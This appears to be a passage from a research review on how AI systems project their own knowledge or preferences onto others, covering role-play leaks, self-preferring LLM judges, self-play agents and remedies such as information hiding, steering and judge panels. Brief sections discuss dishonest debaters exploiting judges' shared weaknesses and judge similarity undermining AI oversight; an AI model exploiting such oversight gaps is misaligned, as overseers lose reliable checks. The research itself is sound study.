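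But a system's errors can also grow as its partners become less like it, even without projection. An agent that repeats one fixed routine will do worse with less familiar partners, even if it never predicts what they will do. The own-state test, which changes the system's own state, is therefore much more informative, but few researchers have tried it.

In the table, "shown" means that an experiment or the system's design establishes the premise, and "inferred" means that only indirect evidence supports it. In the role-play entries, a character's reply counts as the model's estimate of what the character would say.

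| Area | Needs an estimate of another mind | Supplies its own response | Error grows with the difference | Changing its own state changes the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human choice | Shown | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred, from choices assigned to fictional students |
| Language-model judges | Shown when they replace human raters, false when they check facts | Inferred | Untested | Untested |
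| Self-play partners | Shown for play with strangers | Shown for the Overcooked planner, false for the lever agents | Shown, but partly due to inexperience | Shown for the planner, untested for trained agents |
| Debaters and critics | Inferred | Inferred from overconfidence, probably false after training on a judge | Untested | Untested |
| Assistants | Shown for role-play, inferred for explanations | Shown for role-play, doubtful for explanations | Inferred for role-play, doubtful for explanations | Shown for role-play, untested for explanations |

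The Overcooked planner and the role-playing models come closest to satisfying all four premises, but they fail in different ways. The planner calculates one joint plan and takes its partner's next move from it, so a developer could fix it by adding a separate model of the partner. Most role-playing models can already identify what their character knows, but they still reveal the hidden fact. Both systems fit the definition of self-projection, so failures that fit it don't necessarily share a cause.

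Assistants may also draw on their own preferences when they give advice. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared 29 models' answers to a questionnaire about risk-taking with the advice they gave on dilemmas from 254 people. For each additional unit of a model's risk score, it recommended the riskier option 5.1 percentage points more often. The risk score of the person asking had no detectable effect. This isn't clear evidence of projection, because a model can recommend what it thinks is best without predicting what the person would choose.

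### Cases with no estimate to distort

An AI judge that approves its own faulty program has misjudged the program, and understanding other people better would not correct that. The argument for a single failure can still apply to judges that stand in for human raters, but it then leaves out much of the research on self-preference.

Self-play raises a harder problem, because the agents in the lever game store no belief about their partner. It makes more sense to say that they trained with copies of themselves and have no estimate of their partner. A defender of the single-failure view could reply that their behaviour amounts to an implicit estimate, since an agent that always pulls the fourth lever acts as if its partner will pull it too. But then any change in which lever the agent pulls would automatically count as a change in its estimate, so the own-state test could not fail and would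 tell us nothing.

A critic that has learned to exploit one judge has the opposite problem from projection, and it would probably be more honest if it relied more on its own standards.

### Knowing what a character knows and leaking anyway

The role-play results don't fit the argument neatly either, because most of the models correctly estimated what the character knew but didn't use that estimate. Zhang found the contradiction even within single replies. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot where the envelope was hidden. In scenes with newly invented characters, the models also leaked information that wasn't spoken, with net use of 60.6 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72.0 for private messages it couldn't read.

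Research on the internal workings of models suggests how this could happen. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They copied small parts of a model's internal state from one text to another and checked how its answers changed.

One part held the colour. Replacing it changed the model's answer about as strongly when the question was about reality as when it was about Anna's belief, so this part did not record whether the colour was a belief or a fact. Another part, at the position of the question, selected whether the model would answer with the real colour or the one Anna believed. The pattern held in models from three families.

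If models use the same machinery for open-ended writing, a model could select Anna's view when asked about it directly but fail to when writing as Anna. That would explain why role-playing models can describe what a character knows and still leak information the character lacks. But Steele and colleagues tested only short texts with one-word answers, so the link to role-play is speculative.

*Mechanist* (2026) reports a related result about attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text. In one test, the prompt stated that a speaker wrongly believed hydrogen's atomic number was 3, then asked what the speaker thought. The model gave the true number, 1. When the researchers strengthened the heads associated with other people's beliefs, it answered 3. In other failures, someone else's false belief distorted the model's answers about facts. A general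 difficulty in tracking which information belongs to whom could explain both kinds of failure, while projection can't explain the second.

In a more extreme example, *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) gave two copies of a model different priorities for choosing a delivery service, then let one copy draw directly on the other's stored internal state. When asked which priority it had originally received, that copy named its partner's about half the time, as often as it would have if it had ignored which priority belonged to which copy. It never made this mistake when the partner sent a signed text message instead. Ordinary assistants don't share memory this way, so the experiment only illustrates how a system can receive information without keeping track of whose it is.

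Models may also represent other people's views less reliably than the full facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' internal representations of the all-knowing perspective were fairly stable, but their representations of another person's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes in wording. This fits Zhang's finding that small changes in format could make a character start leaking.

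### Does a model have a self to project?

A deeper objection is that a language model may have no particular self. It learned from text by millions of people and can write as any of them, so it is unclear whose response it would be projecting.

Blandfort and Pawar provide the most thorough evidence on this. They compared what 12 models predicted about themselves with what they predicted about AI agents in general, using nine evaluations that included tests of lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The table shows how well each kind of prediction correlated with the model's own behaviour.

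| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models saw the exact items, other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 on average). Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves. Asking about "you" did clearly make the answers more flattering. When models saw only a description, they estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

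Models often had distinctive habits but could not describe them. In some of the evaluations, which required agents to follow a company's policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation in a model's behaviour was not shared with other models.

Projection requires only that a system has its own response, not that it can describe its habits. The chess player in simulation theory can predict an opponent's move without an accurate picture of her own playing style.

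The results still count against one kind of projection. If models had used their own tendencies to predict how AI agents in general behave, those predictions should have matched their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but any such advantage was very small. However, the study did not test predictions about people, and it measured tendencies across many situations. A model that projects may need only its response to the question at hand. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model might represent a single upcoming answer while computing it, whereas no single computation contains the rate at which it does something across many conversations.

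Most of the evidence for self-knowledge concerns single answers or momentary states. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, for example, a particular word in their next answer, or which option they would choose in a moral dilemma after thinking it through. The models had to predict without reasoning first, so they couldn't write out the answer and then report it. On average, they predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021).

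Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, effectively ran an own-state test with the model itself as the target. He inserted a pattern of internal activity linked to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injected thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. Newer models may do better.

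In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge that a model might have but not report. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer a question correctly. A different model's internal state usually worked about as well, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own state gave an advantage of about 5%, but in maths it gave none.

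Other studies give more reason to doubt that models can introspect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple classifier given only a representation of the input did as well as the models on the introspection tests the paper examined. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model predicted it.

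Together, these studies suggest that models have some access, though unreliable, to what they are about to say, and know very little about how they tend to behave. A model could therefore use its sense that an explanation is clear to predict whether a beginner will find it clear. It is less likely to infer from its own caution that other people must be cautious.

Changing how a model describes itself also seems to have little effect on how well it reasons about others. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the internal signal that three small models use to refuse harmful requests. The models then attributed much more consciousness and agency to themselves, but their scores on three tests of reasoning about other minds, including the stories about characters who lack a fact, did not change significantly.

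Developers can also give a model a new description of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that training on such descriptions changed what models said they would accept, such as modification or replacement. An own-state test therefore has to change the knowledge or preference that could affect the prediction, because changing only the model's self-description could leave its predictions about others the same even if it projects its own states onto them.

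### A conjecture about training models to answer

Several of the language-model failures may share a cause, though this is a conjecture. Pretraining favors networks that track what each writer or speaker knows. Later training may reward the assistant for giving the correct answer whenever the network can produce it, even if the character it is playing would not know it. The network might then learn to treat whoever is speaking as knowing everything the network knows. The same habit could lead it to overestimate what a listener or a fictional character knows.

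This is a conjecture, and some evidence is against it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes evidence that further training to follow instructions makes models' representations of other people's beliefs more reliable. Five of the six proprietary models in Zhang's main tests leaked little, and these models have presumably had extensive training to give correct answers. Developers may also train models to admit ignorance, which could counteract the effect.

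One could test the conjecture directly by running Zhang's scenes on a model after pretraining and again after each later stage. The conjecture would become much more plausible if leaks increased after training that rewards correct answers and fell after training in which characters had to admit what they didn't know. It still couldn't explain the lever or Hanabi agents, which never learned from text.

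### When a remedy should transfer

The five areas probably contain several failures rather than one. Some language models let information they have affect what they write for someone who lacks it. Judges may apply their own taste or repeat their own mistakes. Self-play agents learn habits that only their copies share, and trained critics learn a particular judge's weaknesses. A system can have more than one of these problems.

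A remedy for one failure should therefore work on another only if both share the cause it acts on. Hiding a fact from a model should stop the model from leaking it, but can't help a self-play agent that has no extra facts and has never played with a different partner. Practice with varied partners might help that agent, but a judge that can't spot a certain bug may still miss it no matter how many styles of code it was trained on.

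If one remedy reduces two failures, that doesn't prove the failures share a cause, because the remedy may work for a different reason in each case. For example, a model that gets better at programming may approve fewer of its own faulty programs and also write clearer instructions for beginners. Neither improvement would show that the model had become better at predicting other minds.

The following sections give each remedy one of four transfer verdicts in each area.

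| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shown | An experiment in that area found that the remedy reduced the error |
| Argued only | There is a good reason to expect the remedy to work, such as a probable shared cause, but no experiment in that area has measured its effect |
| Untested | There is neither a relevant experiment nor a good reason to expect the remedy to work |
| Fails | An experiment that could have detected a useful benefit found none, or found that the remedy made the error worse |

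A small study that finds no benefit isn't enough to give a remedy the verdict "fails". For instance, if the only evidence on warnings were the muffled-word experiment, in which seven participants were warned, the verdict would be "untested". If a remedy works for some models or tasks but not others, the verdict applies only to the conditions that the researchers tested.

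## Remedies that hide information or remove signs of the self

A system's error about another mind depends on *w*, the weight it gives its own response, and on how far that response is from the other's. Advice to allow for what other people don't know is meant to lower *w*. Developers can instead reduce the distance by withholding from the model the fact that the other person doesn't know. The model's own response then becomes a better estimate of the other person's, and a high *w* does less harm. In the earnings experiment by Camerer and colleagues, for example, students who had not seen the 1980 earnings guessed the other group's predictions without bias.

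Developers control what a model reads, so they can withhold information from it, whereas nobody can make a person forget something they already know. When a model judges answers that include its own, developers can also disguise which one it wrote. They can also make an agent's habits differ from those of its copies.

### Showing a model only what its character perceives

In Zhang's role-play scenes, the model read the whole scene along with a record of what its character could hear, see and understand. Zhang used this record to build a "character view" that kept the events the character could follow and replaced the others with whatever remained observable, such as "Alex appears to put something away."

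With the character view, net use of hidden facts fell from 60.7 points to zero across the 11 open-weight models. This was inevitable, since a model can't repeat a fact it hasn't read. Characters still passed on the facts they were allowed to know, 0.6 points more often than before, which is a more useful finding. Deleting the hidden events entirely also stopped the leaks, but characters then reported the observable part of an event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

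A game engine can supply an accurate record of who perceived what. Without that record, the model has to do the filtering itself. One of two prompts Zhang tested for this told the model to list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This prompt lowered net use by 64.7% on average, while use of speech that a translator had made understandable fell by only 2.0 points.

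Models varied widely around the average. Four models, including Gemma 4 31B, wrote lists without the hidden facts and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, so they were still in its context when it answered. Six models often listed inaudible speech as heard.

When Zhang asked models to filter the scene themselves, they often removed too much. Qwen3.8 27B reduced one line to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese. The model's use of permitted foreign speech fell from 86% to zero. Across six models, self-filtering lowered permitted use by 28.6 points for foreign speech and 41.2 points for private messages. The character view lowered each by less than 4 points.

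### Asking a copy that never saw the information

Christian and Mazor found that information has to be absent from the whole conversation, not just from a clean version of the text. In their study of decisions about people, they left each original case in the conversation, added a version without race or gender, and told the model to consider only that version. GPT-4.1's answers were then 7.25 away from those of a copy that had never seen the original, compared with 3.85 for its ordinary answers.

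Showing the model that copy's answer worked much better. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 mostly adopted it, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group. But the researchers themselves had removed the details from the copy's prompt. When the models had to write that prompt, Qwen2.5 usually left in gendered pronouns.

A model that makes the final decision can also reject its copy's answer. In a related test, GPT-4.1 judged disputes between the user and someone else after seeing the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user. It accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Developers could avoid this by using the copy's verdict directly.

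### Disguising who wrote an answer

A judge's own writing may contain clues to who wrote it even when nobody names the author. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to remove those clues in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Their judges compared two answers to a reading-comprehension question, each with a short justification. The important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

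After the edits, judges chose the correct answer more often. Accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2, so both still usually chose their own wrong answers. The edits don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse, since human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 pairs, and the same edits changed judges' votes much less when neither answer was their own.

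Disguising a judge's own answer can also stop the judge from choosing it when it deserves to win. When Mahbub and Feng included cases where the judge's own answer was correct, the disguise raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown strong self-preference.

It is less clear that the edits work by preventing recognition. Mistral Small identified its own answers 8% of the time before the edits and 7% afterwards, yet its accuracy improved more than that of the other three judges in the follow-up test. When Roytburg and colleagues retested three of the original judges on this task, only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. Any improvement in the other two probably came from correcting poor judgement.

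Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this fuller disguise to work better, but self-recognition and self-preference both increased. The researchers think that once the answers no longer differed in style, judges chose the one they agreed with. A judge might also weaken an answer it disagrees with while paraphrasing it, which could produce the same result.

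If a judge model prefers its own answers because it agrees with them, disguising who wrote them cannot remove the preference completely. The judge would also have to ignore its own belief about which answer is correct, and developers use judges because they want that belief.

Programs make it easier to separate style from shared mistakes, because another model can restyle the code and keep its bugs. Mahbub and Feng did this with programs by two Llama models and had each model judge its own faulty programs against GPT-4o's working ones. Restyling raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 39% to 50% but left Llama 3.1 70B's at 37%. Style seems to explain some of Llama 3.3's errors, but both models still chose the faulty program at least half the time, as one would expect if they missed the same bugs when judging as when writing.

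### Steering a judge's internal activations

Developers can also change the judge's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads, without changing the text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which summary was better. The researchers calculated the average difference between the judge's activations in biased and unbiased judgments, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations while it judged. In a second version, an algorithm searched for an addition that would make the judge choose the other summary when its own was worse.

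The table shows how many votes each method changed when the prompt hid authorship. It also includes ordinary further training on examples of good and bad verdicts.

| Method | Wrong votes for own summary | Correct votes for own summary | Correct votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |

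An ideal method would change every vote in the first column and none in the others. A judge that voted against itself every time would change 100%, 100% and 0%. Steering by average difference came fairly close to that, so it may have replaced a bias towards the judge's own summaries with a bias against them. The optimised version changed about half of the correct votes, as many as random voting would. Further training corrected fewer biased votes but changed far fewer of the votes that should have stayed the same.

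Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference doesn't correspond to a single direction in the activations. They tested steering mainly on one judge and one task, so it might work better with others.

### Other-Play

Self-play agents usually have no extra fact to hide. Other-Play, the method behind the more successful bot in the board game club, instead makes their private conventions unreliable during training. Hu and colleagues start with the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In each training game, the agent plays with a copy whose equivalent options have randomly different labels. If π is the agent's way of playing and φ is a relabelling, training maximises

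*the average, over all φ, of the score when π plays with φ(π)*

In the lever game, the nine levers that pay 1.0 are interchangeable, so an agent that always pulls the fourth will match its relabelled copy only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so relabelling never changes it, and an agent that pulls it earns 0.9 every time.

In Hanabi, the card colours are interchangeable. Shuffling them raised the average cross-play score of a leading self-play method from 2.52 to 15.32. But some private conventions survived, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling can't disrupt this convention because its meaning doesn't depend on which colour is hinted.

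### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning can prevent such conventions without a list of symmetries. An agent chooses each move as if a simple, fixed policy, usually one that acts at random, had made all the earlier moves. A random player's hint that a card is green means only that the card is green, so the agent has no reason to read more into it. The agent still has a reason to give useful hints because it expects sensible play from then on.

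*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains 0.5 if he passes. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point.

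Self-play agents use the light as a code, but about half learn one code and the rest learn the opposite. When paired with agents they didn't train with, they gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise, so they average near zero. A Bob trained by Off-Belief Learning ignores the light and passes, so using the light is worth only 0.5 to Alice. Ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 points even if they trained separately.

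Developers can repeat the process, so that a second-level agent interprets earlier moves as if a first-level agent had made them, and so on. Each level lets agents infer more from a partner's choices. The table gives average Hanabi scores, counting a game that ends in a third wrong play as zero. The last column shows results with a bot trained to imitate people.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the bot that imitates people |
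|---|---|---|---|
| Leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, first level | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first level uses almost no conventions and still scores nearly 21 points. Hu and colleagues also proved that a given starting policy leads to only one final policy, so separately trained agents should in principle learn to play the same way.

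The method requires a model that estimates the hidden cards as if the fixed policy had made the earlier moves, and a simulator that can continue the game from those estimates. It also needs players to take turns. In a game where all players move once, at the same time, it is identical to ordinary self-play. It therefore fails in the lever game, which Other-Play can solve.

### Learning the symmetries

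Other-Play needs to know a game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, instead trained several agents by self-play, then searched for ways to relabel the agents' actions and observations that kept their scores high. These relabellings don't have to be true symmetries of the game, so they can also disrupt conventions that true symmetries leave intact.

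In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 in cross-play. Agents trained with all 120 true colour relabellings averaged 8.61, and ordinary self-play agents averaged 4.02. Other-Play, which needs to know the symmetries in advance, scored about 22 in earlier work with a different underlying training method, so the learned relabellings roughly match its best results without that knowledge.

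The results in OvercookedV2 were much weaker. Learned relabellings raised the cross-play score in one kitchen from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap narrowed mostly because the agents got worse at playing with their own partners.

Some coordination problems can't be solved by relabelling. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers, fail to match, and get a second try. One has to switch and the other has to stay, but relabelling the levers doesn't settle who should switch. With three levers, both can move to the one neither pulled. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore adds a signal, based on what both partners are attending to, that agents can use when no symmetry helps.

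### What could developers hide from debaters and assistants?

Filtering removes knowledge, so the model's own response moves closer to the other person's. Disguise and steering are meant to stop a judge from favouring its own work without changing its tastes or beliefs. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning reduce the usefulness of habits that only a copy would share. All these remedies require identifying in advance what to remove, which explains why list-first prompts fail when the model writes a bad list.

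A debater has to see the solution it is arguing about, but developers could show a copy of the debater only what the judge will see, without the debater's private notes, and ask the copy whether the argument is convincing. This could catch an objection that makes sense only with the notes. It wouldn't reliably catch a step that is obvious to the debater but too hard for a weaker judge, because the copy is as capable as the debater.

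Christian and Mazor mention a related idea from debate research, cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier version of its opponent. That version hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. This helps against evasive debaters but doesn't address projection.

Developers could also hide the judge's opinions from a debater, to stop it from arguing whatever the judge wants to hear. But hiding them would remove evidence about how the judge differs from the debater, which could make projection worse.

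Assistants have a similar problem. To explain the warning on a packet of ibuprofen, an assistant has to know what ACE inhibitors are. It could write the explanation with the full medical notes, then ask a copy without them what the patient should do. If the copy can't tell, the explanation probably left out something from the notes. But this test won't show that the patient needs a definition of ACE inhibitors, because the copy learned what they are in training, and removing text from the conversation doesn't remove that knowledge.

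The table gives the transfer verdicts for these remedies.

| Area | Hiding information | Disguising authorship or steering | Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human choice | Fails for GPT-4o's own reasoning | Untested | Untested |
| Language-model judges | Untested | Shown for synonyms, and for steering on biased votes only; fails for paraphrasing by the judge | Untested |
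| Self-play partners | Untested | Untested | Shown |
| Debaters and critics | Argued only, for private notes | Untested | Untested |
| Assistants | Shown for role-play, argued only for explanations | Untested | Untested |

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict which gambles people would choose, it relied too heavily on working out which gamble was better. But its predictions were even less accurate when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

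## Remedies that vary the partner or the judge

Developers can add other partners or judges instead of hiding information from a model or disguising its work. An agent that trains with many partners can't rely on them all sharing its habits, and when several judges vote, their individual preferences may cancel out.

Training with varied partners can teach an agent to watch what its partner does, which lowers *w*, the weight on its own response. A panel of judges doesn't change each judge's *w*. If three judges, each with a *w* of 0.5, predict how readers will rate an essay, half of their average prediction still comes from their own ratings. The panel helps only if the average of those ratings is closer to the readers' ratings than a single judge's rating is.

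### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 Overcooked agents by ordinary self-play. The agents differed only in their random numbers, so they could settle on different habits. The researchers saved a copy of each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with varied habits and skill levels. They then trained a new agent with all 96. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

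The new agent needed the less skilled partners in its training. When it was paired with a program that imitated people, the team delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with fully trained partners alone. Also varying the design of the partners' networks did not improve the result further (9.9). Less skilled partners probably help because they lead the agent into many unusual situations. That would fit the later finding by Gessler and colleagues that agents in the original Overcooked kitchens mostly lacked experience.

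In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. They delivered more dishes with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or alongside a program that imitated people. They also preferred it to all three. It used the two cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

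However, the human data was fairly easy to beat, because the researchers had recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the imitation program for training. Varied artificial partners might not work better than an imitation program built from a large collection of human games.

Varied partners also help only if the agent can learn something about a new partner before it has to choose. In the one-turn lever game, nearly all the training partners would pull one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0, so an agent trained with them would do no better with a new partner than an ordinary self-play agent. If the game had 20 turns, the agent could see which lever its partner pulled and pull the same one.

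Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in OvercookedV2, where partners have to communicate. The table shows Gessler and colleagues' results. The first three columns of scores are for cross-play between agents trained separately by the same method, and the last is for a Fictitious Co-Play agent paired with a copy of itself.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play with its copy |
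|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe button, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 64 |
| Recipe button, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 86 |
| Delivery feedback, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 35 |
| Delivery feedback, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 95 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 22 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 45 |

Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in four kitchens, but its scores there were still far below the 145 to 194 that self-play agents score with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population of training partners might help, though Strouse and colleagues had already warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large one. A Fictitious Co-Play agent also never trains with a partner that is trying to adapt to it, so two of them may each wait for the other to lead.

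### Partners who can change their ways

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) addresses this by training with partners who are partly flexible. If an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play joined a kitchen where all the cooks follow a slow routine, it would learn that routine and keep to it. A better colleague might try a faster routine, see whether the others follow, and return to the slow one if they don't.

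The researchers begin with self-play agents, pair them all with each other, and group those that score well with the same partners. They treat each group as following one convention. Next they train more flexible agents, each able to follow several conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the flexible partners, so it has to find out what each partner can do.

The table compares the two methods in three games where some conventions pay more than others. Scores are percentages of a normalised maximum.

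| Game | Fixed partners, Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners, ConventionPlay | Flexible partners, Fictitious Co-Play | Flexible partners, ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Sharing out factory work | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the first game, most of the other agents adopted a fixed partner's convention within one to three turns. The ConventionPlay agent tried better options for three to six turns before adopting it, so it did slightly worse with fixed partners but much better with flexible ones. All of the partners were artificial, and a person might find it annoying to work with an agent that keeps testing alternatives. The Hanabi study with SmartBot showed that people don't always prefer the partner that scores well.

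### Panels of judges

For language-model judges, the corresponding remedy is to use a panel. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families judged answers better than one large model. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own answers, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

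*0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%*

If they all make the same errors, they always vote together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, extends this to larger groups. As a group of independent judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each judge is right more than half the time, but falls if each is right less than half the time. For example, the majority of three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time. A panel could therefore make judgments less accurate on questions where most models' tastes differ from people's.

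Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent judges really are. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the models were in effect predicting a human majority. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

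*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap.

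The best single judge practically tied with the panel on this dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. But the best judge was Qwen3 32B on the main dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A developer may not know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still protect against a bad choice.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random numbers used in training did not eliminate their shared errors. Language models' mistakes are less arbitrary than the conventions agents develop in self-play, probably because the models learn from much of the same text, so a new training run is not enough to vary those mistakes.

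### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often avoid self-preference by choosing a judge that didn't write any of the answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, show that this isn't enough. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rate two models as alike just because both are usually right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

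*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. By chance, both would be right 49% of the time and would share a wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), for a total of 52%. If they agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

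Nine judges then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy (the correlations between similarity and marks then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate.

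Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two benchmarks. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, panels of better models will contain fewer independent opinions, although each member will also make fewer mistakes. These 130 models date from early 2025 or before, but the panels Kohli tested in 2026 included newer models and their errors were still strongly correlated.

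*Who Judges Matters* tested whether judges on a panel prefer answers from related models. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from those same families, but never answers they had written themselves. As in the medical study, the researchers compared different judges' votes on the same answers, so a judge wouldn't look biased just because its family's answers were better. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three.

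Judges from all four model families favoured answers from their own family, by 6.7 points on average. In the statistical model, accounting for how predictable each judge found the text reduced this preference by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it. Changing the panel's make-up altered the winner in 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel that weighted the families equally. A developer should therefore balance the families on a panel, though an answer from a family with no judge on it would still be at a disadvantage.

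### Juries for debates

Using several judges may also help in debate, though the case for it is theoretical. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, as described by Carro and colleagues, argue that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. Suppose a misleading argument fools each judge 30% of the time. If the judges' weaknesses are independent, it fools a majority of three only 21.6% of the time. If they all have the same weakness, the jury is no safer than a single judge. Independence matters more when developers use a jury to train debaters, because training would reward any argument that exploits a weakness most jurors share.

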